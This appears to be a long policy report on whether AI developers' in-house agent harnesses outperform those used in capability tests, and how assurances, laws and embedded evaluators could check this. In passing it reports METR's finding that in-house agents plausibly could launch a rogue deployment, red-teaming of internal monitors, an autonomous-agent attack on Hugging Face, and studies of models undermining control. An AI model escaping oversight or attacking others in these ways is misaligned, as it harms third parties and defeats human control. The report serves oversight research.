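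In the United States and other common-law countries, someone who relies on a developer's false assurance and loses by it can often sue. To prove fraud, they must usually show that the developer knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A contract can remove that requirement by having the developer warrant that the statement is accurate, so that even an honest error is a breach. But an evaluator would struggle to show much financial loss. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it model access and tokens. Members of the public are most at risk, and they are not parties to the contract. A right to publish a correction without the developer's approval would probably help them more than damages paid to METR. A false assurance to a regulator may also carry statutory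 penalties.

Financial reporting offers a model for holding named executives accountable. Under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify its annual and quarterly reports. Each states that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement or misleading omission. Each also states that they are responsible for the controls that bring information to them and have evaluated those controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

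The duty to maintain controls is the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act most worth copying. It addresses whose knowledge counts, because an officer who must vouch for the company's search for harnesses has a reason to find out which teams have built their own. The threat of prison is less reliable. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Act, was acquitted in 2005 after arguing that subordinates had hidden the company's accounting fraud from him. Several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

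Accounting also has detailed standards and auditors who can inspect the books, but there is no accepted standard for measuring a harness's strength. An executive therefore could not responsibly certify that no better harness exists anywhere in the company, but could certify that the company ran a particular search and comparison and reported the result accurately.

The engineers who built the strongest harness are the most likely to notice a wrong assurance, but only if they can read it. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the checklist answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. The two requests are compatible if the interviews come first, because people who have read the official answers may repeat them. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact employees privately. By the time it published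 its review, METR had completed only one interview and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. This is only mildly reassuring, since employees may not have known what Anthropic had told METR, or may have feared for their jobs. METR's 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called for "much stronger whistleblower protections" so that the public could trust developers to follow their own policies. For assurances, these protections would include at least a confidential way for staff to contact the evaluator and a promise not to retaliate against those who use it, in addition to any legal protection.

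### Whether developers would sign

Lawyers may cut a specific assurance back to something vague, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. The published record gives this objection some support, since the public has seen only summaries of OpenAI's answers and none of Anthropic's. But Anthropic completed a checklist with fairly strict questions, though outsiders can't tell which assumptions it confirmed. This suggests companies will answer more precise questions in private than in public.

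Some of the developers' caution is reasonable. A description of a new harness could help a competitor, and evaluators can have security breaches. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. The tighter assurance should be easier for developers to accept than a request for the harness, because the main text reveals the size of the gap but almost nothing about the harness's design. The annex is more sensitive and could stay private.

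An evaluator can also let the developer confirm, qualify or refuse each clause separately. If the developer refused to state a tolerance, that would not prove there is a gap, but the evaluator could leave a wider margin in its conclusions. This works only if the evaluator is free to report the refusal, which its agreements with developers may prevent.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its reports. The two sides understood informally that the review would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions, and METR says it made no changes that it considered problematic. It could publish anything that depended only on access or information that had since become public. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI "would have had the legal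 right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If METR had learned from confidential material that an assurance was false, OpenAI could apparently have stopped it from saying so publicly. METR warns readers not to treat these evaluations as robust formal oversight.

The 2026 pilot gave METR more freedom because the four companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also leave the pilot without public notice. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. As long as participation is voluntary, a developer can decline to take part if it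 dislikes a precise question, so an evaluator that insists on an answer risks losing access to the model.

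## Disclosure to the public and to regulators

A legislature can require a developer to disclose information about its in-house harness, whereas an evaluator can only ask. If it does, it has to decide how much developers must reveal and who may see the information. A developer that discloses voluntarily has to make the same two decisions.

### What each level of disclosure shows

| What the developer discloses | What a reader can conclude about parity | What the reader still cannot tell |
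|---|---|---|
| That a stronger in-house harness exists | Parity fails on at least some tasks | Which tasks, and by how much |
| The harness's general features and the staff's usual budgets | Whether the test lacked an obvious feature or had a much smaller budget | How much the difference changed the result |
| Scores for both harnesses on the same tasks | Whether parity holds on those tasks, within the margin of error | How the harnesses compare on other tasks, and whether the developer entered its strongest one |
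| The harness itself | Whatever the reader can measure by running it | What staff-only data and permissions add, and how later versions perform |

Readers who learn that a stronger harness exists should be less confident in a claim that a model can't do something, but they can't judge how much less. The news is more useful to an official who can demand documents. As Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, that power does little good if regulators don't know what to ask for.

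A description of features and budgets can expose an obvious weakness in a test. Suppose the testers allowed 2 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber task, while staff routinely allow 50 million. AISI's example of a model that rises from 5% to 30% over that range suggests that the larger budget alone could add 25 percentage points. Readers have no such estimate for most features. If they learn that the staff's harness keeps notes between sessions, they can't tell whether the notes add one point or thirty. But a tester can build a similar feature and try it, so a good description may help to close a performance gap even though it doesn't show the gap's size.

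Scores for both the test harness and the in-house harness are direct evidence of the gap between them. A reader can add the in-house advantage, with its margin of error, to the test score and compare the total with any danger threshold. Results for each task are more useful than an average because they would show whether the in-house harness scores higher only on the most dangerous tasks. A developer that won't publish in-house scores could still run the model in the strongest public harness and publish that score beside its own test result. Like the comparison with a shipped agent, this could show that the test was weak but would reveal little about the harness staff use.

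An outsider who has the developer's internal agent harness can measure the gap between it and the evaluation harness on tasks the developer never tried, or use the internal harness for the test. Both require access to the model, which is a separate problem if the model is unreleased.

Developers sometimes disclose more revealing facts before less revealing ones. Anthropic published scores for two harnesses on the Opus 4.6 kernel task without describing the stronger one. Google has disclosed much of Cogentic's design but no scores comparing it with another harness. Anthropic's two scores give more information about parity, though only for one task.

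### Proposals for what developers should report

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers write a system card before their own staff begin to use a highly advanced system. The card would describe the system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures to cleared employees and relevant government agencies. Stix and colleagues count prompts and retrieval databases (stores of text that a system can search) as parts of a system, because they strongly influence what it can do. A card written on these terms would therefore describe at least part of the in-house harness. If the developer also ran the evaluations on the system that staff were about to use, nobody would need a parity claim. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer developers better security and access to energy in return for this kind of transparency.

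Existing reporting standards focus on the tests. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. At the time, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons, so it was relevant to Anthropic's inability claim about novel biological weapons but not to the one about automated AI research. METR staff contributed to STREAM and to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Readers can learn little about parity from even a very thorough account of a test unless it also covers the in-house harness.

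In June 2025, METR published its views on disclosure in a post titled *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* After the 2026 pilot with four developers, METR still saw a need for "clearer standards for what should be disclosed to the assessor and the public".

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects, and they rate how sensitive each would be to disclose. None of the 14 compares harnesses, but three would reveal something about in-house agents:

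- **Use of computing power.** Companies would report how much goes to each activity, including running models for their own staff. They already track this closely, but Chan and colleagues rate the figures as highly sensitive because they show a company's resources relative to its competitors'. A rise could mean that staff allow larger budgets per task, or only that more of them use agents.
- **Permission lists.** These would show which actions agents may take and which need human approval. Sensitivity is moderate to high, and practice may be looser than the list.
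- **Scores on AI research tasks.** Sensitivity is low, but the scores depend on the harness, and companies may report them selectively.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect each company's secrets but would help little in judging parity. An average advantage of five points across four developers' in-house harnesses could mean that each has five, or that one has twenty and the others none. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would find the figures hard to verify.

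### The EU Code's model reports

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to send the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial copy of the terms. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must describe "how the model was elicited" and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The samples can include trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work, which would show many of the test harness's tools. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also describe the resources its testers had.

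Some of the reporting duties concern in-house use. Signatories must describe how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They must also describe at a high level the techniques and assets, including other AI systems, that they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months. A developer whose agents help build its next model would have to mention them, but could probably do so without describing their harness.

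No reporting duty requires developers to disclose scores for both the evaluation harness and the one their staff use. But the Code's elicitation clause requires tests to match the model's expected use, so the AI Office could ask how the developer established the match. It could also question the developer's safety margin, the allowance that the Code requires for uncertainties such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations". If a developer had allowed ten points for weak elicitation, the AI Office could ask whether that would cover the difference in scores between the two harnesses.

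Signatories may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it, so they can't withhold elicitation details as trade secrets. For the public, they commit only to publishing summaries "as necessary". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods that eight companies report with those in the Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests. Such a comparison can show which methods a company omits from its public reports, but not whether its staff have better ones.

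Signatories must also update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Examples of such changes include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", and a new in-house harness may bring both. Kwon and Casper object that the developer decides what is material. A developer could treat each of twenty small improvements as immaterial even if together they made the agent much stronger.

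It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act covers models that never go on sale. Kwon and Casper point to a recital under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Since a harness turns a model into a working agent, this reading would cover most internal agents that a developer uses in the EU. But Kwon and Casper write that for internal-only systems regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's risk procedures, because the Code ties Model Reports to placing a model on the market. They also call key boundaries of the Act untested. A developer whose staff used a model only in California would have a further argument that it owed no report.

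According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance with the AI Act without following the Code, and the European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers' internal use of their models. Its effective date is January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office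 of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ..." every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

The law does not mention harnesses. It covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so it does not apply to very capable models trained with less computing. For the models it covers, it applies to agents indirectly. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute. The model makes most of the decisions in an agent, so its contribution would usually be material. A developer that assessed internal use seriously would therefore have to consider the harness, but its summary does not have to describe the harness or compare it with the one used in the tests.

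The public sees none of these summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and within the Office of Emergency Services only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The office's annual public report, due from 2027, will cover safety incidents but not internal use. Developers must publish test results when they make a model available to third parties, but giving access for evaluation doesn't count as making it available. A developer could therefore have METR test an internal-only model without having to publish a report.

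Officials don't get much detail either. Kwon and Casper note that developers must give them summaries but not the underlying data, and that SB 53 provides no independent way to verify those summaries. The law also requires developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but it doesn't define "extensively". It is therefore unclear whether the requirement covers an agent that one team runs overnight at great expense.

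SB 53's ban on false statements may matter more for parity than its reporting duties do. A developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban isn't limited to public documents, so it could cover a written assurance to an evaluator. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The safety manager in the earlier example, who didn't know about the security team's harness, acted in good faith. Whether the statement was reasonable would probably depend on how hard the company had looked for such a harness.

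Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest of these developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may deter a false statement more than the fine does.

The whistleblower rules protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer who built the strongest harness may not qualify, and the amendments removed contractors from the rules. Protected employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but the rules do not protect reports to an outside evaluator. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. An in-house advantage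 of ten points alone might not meet that test, but it could if the company had told an evaluator that no advantage existed. Other employees who report violations keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

Even perfect reporting under SB 53 would not stop a developer from using a dangerous agent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". SB 53 does make developers legally accountable for following their frameworks. If a framework required a harness comparison before internal use, skipping it would be a violation, but each developer writes its own framework.

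### New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to those of SB 53 as of January 2026. A large developer must describe how it assesses risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" and send regulators confidential quarterly summaries. As in California, the duty covers in-house harnesses only as far as the developer's own assessment does.

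RAISE differs in other respects. Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew every two years. Officials learn from registration which companies to question, but not which internal agents those companies have. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the Act. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so its reach may depend on where a developer's staff work.

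At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. "Code" could include a harness, so this would be the most revealing duty discussed here. But the bill defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only such releases. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out, unless an employee reported it.

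### Objections to disclosure

A good harness can be a valuable trade secret, which is a stronger objection to releasing the harness than to publishing scores. But a rival who learns from published scores that a better harness doubled a model's success rate knows that it is worth looking for one. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from public documents, provided they describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full text for five years. If a developer noted that it had removed a comparison of two harnesses, readers would at least know that the comparison existed.

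Disclosure could also help attackers. Criminals could use a harness built for network attacks, and published scores could show thieves which company's agent is most worth stealing. METR accepts in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and that developers need not share everything. Confidential filing reduces the risk but gives attackers a second place to steal the material from. Regulators therefore have good reason to collect scores and budgets, which would be of little use to a thief, and to leave the code with the developer.

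Some disclosures will go out of date within weeks. Suppose a developer can tolerate an in-house advantage of up to ten points. It measures an advantage of four points at the start of a quarter, and its engineers then add three points a month. The advantage reaches the limit after two months, so for the final month it is above the limit while the developer's latest filing still gives it as four. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem with a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February.

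The developer could fix this by promising to report whenever the advantage passes a preset threshold, as in the tighter assurance described earlier. Quarterly filings would still be useful because a series would show how fast the advantage was changing. Each comparison also remains good evidence about tests the developer ran at about the same time.

The most serious objection is that a duty to disclose known gaps rewards developers for not looking for them. SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment", so a company that never compares its harnesses has no comparison to summarise. The company must explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, but it can leave harnesses out of that explanation.

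Regulators could remove this reward by requiring the comparison, or by assuming a large gap wherever a developer hasn't measured one. In the earlier example, where the evaluator's harness succeeded on 21% of tasks, an assumed gap of 25 points would put the in-house agent at 46%, over the 40% danger threshold. The developer would have a strong reason to spend about $4,000 on a comparison that could show the agent was below the threshold. The EU Code's safety margin comes closest to this idea, but each signatory chooses the size of its own margin.

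### Giving different readers different amounts

Tiered disclosure would meet many of these objections. The public would learn that a developer had compared its harnesses, when it had done so, and whether the in-house advantage was within a stated tolerance. A regulator would also receive the scores for each task, the budgets, and a list of the harnesses the developer had considered. If the regulator lacked the skill or security to examine the harness, an intermediary that both sides trust, such as a government laboratory or an independent evaluator, could do so and report the result.

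Kwon and Casper acknowledge that such arrangements are hard to set up, because they need secure facilities, expert staff and rules that protect commercial secrets. But other industries have managed it. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial protocols before they begin testing. Like drug regulators, AI regulators could have developers file the in-house harness, the tasks and the tolerance before they run a comparison. That would stop a developer from trying several sets of tasks and reporting only the most flattering result.

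In its 2026 pilot, METR concluded that in-house agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge (*Progress Report March - June 2026*, 2026). The public gained from having METR as an intermediary, because outsiders without its access could not have reached that conclusion with the same confidence. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, so the pilot was not designed to show the public which developer had the strongest in-house agents.

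A tiered system also needs a rule for cases where confidential evidence contradicts a public claim. Suppose a developer's system card reports that a model failed a cyber test, and a later confidential summary shows that the staff's agent passed it. In California, the Attorney General might be able to argue that the system card was misleading, and a lawsuit would make the contradiction public. But the Attorney General would first have to learn of it. The clause that lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to other agencies covers incident reports and employees' reports, but does not mention summaries of internal use.

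## Outside inspection inside the company

A written assurance or a regulatory filing depends on the developer's own search for its strongest harness. An inspector who works inside the company can repeat that search and, if the company cooperates, directly measure the gap between the in-house harness and the test harness.

### How an inspector could test parity

The inspector first needs a list of the agents that staff use. Managers may not know about every private script, but every agent has to send requests to a model. If the developer logs those requests, the inspector can see which programs and accounts use the most tokens, which would reveal heavily used harnesses and any single large run. Scripts that share an account would appear as one entry, so the inspector would have to ask which scripts the largest entries include.

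Inspectors can then interview staff to learn what a harness does that the standard harness doesn't, and which jobs staff would never give to the standard one. Suppose one in 20 of the relevant staff knows about an unusually strong tool. Fifteen interviews with randomly chosen staff would miss it 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$), and bringing that below 10% would take 45 interviews. Using the logs to find and interview the heaviest users should work better.

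Interviews are less reliable for judging how much a harness helps. After reviewing Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, METR recommended a bigger sample, finer response options and a different framing. Even an improved survey would collect only opinions about performance, so the inspector also needs measurements.

The inspector runs the same tasks in both harnesses, with the same model version and budget. As with the tighter assurance described earlier, ruling out a 10-point advantage would take about 200 attempts in each. The inspector should choose the tasks, but staff who know the in-house harness should operate it, because their skill affects the result. Dangerous tasks need an isolated copy of the in-house environment, where a harness that relies on the company's live systems may perform worse.

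A developer that wants to claim parity benefits if its in-house harness does badly in this comparison. One wrong setting or missing tool, possibly an honest mistake, could be enough to cause that. Logs of real work are a good check. If they show the agent regularly finishing jobs that would take a person 30 hours, but the tested copy fails two-hour tasks of the same kind, something is probably wrong with the copy. The logs also show the tokens, retries and permissions that staff normally allow, which the test should match.

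The inspector should pick the logs at random, since staff may prefer to show their successes, and should note where a person stepped in to help. Logs can't replace the comparison, though. Employees' work rarely involves asking an agent to do the most dangerous tasks, such as designing a pathogen, so the logs would contain little evidence about those tasks.

### Having the model without the harness

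An evaluator can have access to a developer's newest model but none of the developer's in-house tools. Under an arrangement with OpenAI, staff of the nonprofit research lab Transluce will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and use some of their own tools and tests. They will also see selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from training and testing. The terms do not mention the harnesses that OpenAI's staff use, so Transluce could find out what an unreleased model does in Transluce's harness without learning what it does in OpenAI's.

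An evaluator with access to the in-house harness but not the unreleased model could test parity better. It could run a released model in both harnesses and measure the gap between the model's two scores. The gap might differ for the unreleased model, as it did between two versions of Claude Opus on CORE-Bench.

An outside evaluator could be given several kinds of access to a harness. They can read the code to see which features it has, or watch an engineer use it to see how staff work. To measure its strength, they need to be able to run tasks on it and count the successes.

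### Access levels and the AEF-1 standard

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below. The table gives the parts most relevant to harnesses.

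| Level | Access to the model | Information about its setup | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers and chains of thought; use versions without refusal training or safety filters | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the model's permissions, tools and harnesses | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it selects tokens, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Non-public configurations for tools and data, and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
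| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal computations | The architecture of the agent's harness, including how it builds prompts and manages the loop | More than 20 business days |

An in-house harness would fall under what Charnock and colleagues call deployment configurations. They want evaluators to know these configurations in order to understand what the deployed system can do. If "deployed" includes use by the developer's own staff, an evaluator at AL1 should learn which harnesses the staff use, and one at AL3 should learn how those harnesses work. If it means only release to customers, in-house harnesses fall outside all three levels.

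On either reading, no level requires the developer to let an evaluator *run* the in-house harness. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine every calculation inside the model and still not know how often the model succeeds with the staff's tools. AL3 does include full internal evaluation reports and transcripts, so the evaluator would see any comparison of harnesses the developer had made.

Deeper access to the model might partly make up for a weak harness. At AL2, an evaluator could fine-tune the model to work well in the test harness, which should help if the developer had trained it for a different one. Fine-tuning takes time, however. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own harnesses, and that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. They consider AL2 access clearly feasible for developers to provide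 today.

They also match the levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. They think AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls best practice and is the minimum, AL2 is the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about current access.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed depends on the claim. An API may be enough to test a model's knowledge of virology, but checking a parity claim means assessing the strength of the in-house harness, so evaluators would arguably need to be able to run it. AEF-1 also recommends giving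 evaluators system prompts, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions at OpenAI, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators' conditions.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. To learn whether a malicious person could fine-tune them to be highly dangerous in biology or cyber, OpenAI tried to do this itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks. METR, one of the reviewers, published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025.

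OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols and tried stronger harnesses. It did not follow advice to run every evaluation with a "best-of-k" method, which keeps the best of several attempts. OpenAI said it expected little gain, based on its own experiments. The reviewers could identify a possible weakness in elicitation, but OpenAI decided whether to do more about it.

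The review did not cover in-house agents because the threat it considered was an outsider with a downloaded model. Its method could still be used to check parity with the in-house harness if an evaluator can't run that harness. The developer would run the comparison, and the evaluator would check the choice of harness, the settings and the transcripts.

Outside assessors needed OpenAI's approval to publish at the time, as METR did for its reports. Under OpenAI's sample contract terms for testing before release, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, as is any work the tester produces by using the model. A tester would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to publish the success rate they measured for an unreleased model in the in-house harness.

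### The pilot with four companies

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the companies' in-house agents. The pilot looked at each company as a whole, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product releases. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

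This made the pilot much more relevant to internal use than an ordinary pre-release test. But METR's account of what the companies provided lists models and information, not working copies of the harnesses their staff used. METR could ask how staff used their agents and test the same models in its own harness, but it would have needed the in-house harnesses to check whether its own was equally strong.

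Developers have let outsiders work on some of their internal systems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in parts of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The exercises tested whether monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, not how capable the agent was, but they suggest that security concerns need not rule out hands-on work with in-house tools.

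### METR at Anthropic

In an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's evidence included staffing figures and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

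The assessment covered in-house agents only through their effect on research, and Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. To show the effect of Anthropic's extensive redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

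While this work was under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The arrangement gives a METR team "employee-like access", intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

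This arrangement comes closest, of those described here, to what a parity test needs, because it includes tools as well as models. But it depends on which tools the risk assessment team can use. If a network security team keeps a powerful harness to itself, METR could have the same access as the risk assessment team and never see that harness. METR would also have to decide that comparing harnesses was worth its time.

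Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. This matters for novel biological weapons, where Anthropic still makes an inability claim. A good comparison might need both SecureBio, which may know better which tasks to run, and METR, which has better access to the tools for running them.

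### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed the release of details about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this kind of incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

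On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the organisations' announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Coverage of in-house agents |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control | Includes whether they have tried this during internal use |
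| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | None stated |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts; a second study of monitoring is provisionally agreed | Indirect, through the monitoring study |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | At least one internal-only model, but no mention of the staff's harnesses |

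These assessments cover how models behave and whether safeguards work, and none is designed to compare the strength of harnesses. Apollo Research's comes nearest, because evidence of what agents did during internal use might also show which tools they had and how long they ran. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says assessors may receive source code and speak to engineers where their evaluation requires it, so assessors studying parity in the future could ask for both.

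The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research says that OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which would rule out a public finding about most internal-only agents. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management would at least know of any problem Transluce found.

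Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack. For a parity test, Slack would be a good place to learn of a harness that one team had built and recommended to others. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like" and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

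### What staff may tell an evaluator

Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. The restriction would still make it harder to find an engineer with a powerful private script, because the inspector would have to know whom to ask for.

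A separate rule, as Mowshowitz quotes the terms, bars Apollo Research from publishing information from these conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a much stronger harness, Apollo Research could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing, much as METR does with its assurance checklists. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. A refusal would therefore have some downside for OpenAI, though readers might not learn what the engineer had said.

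A dispute at OpenAI the month before had raised the question of what employees can safely say. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

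The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

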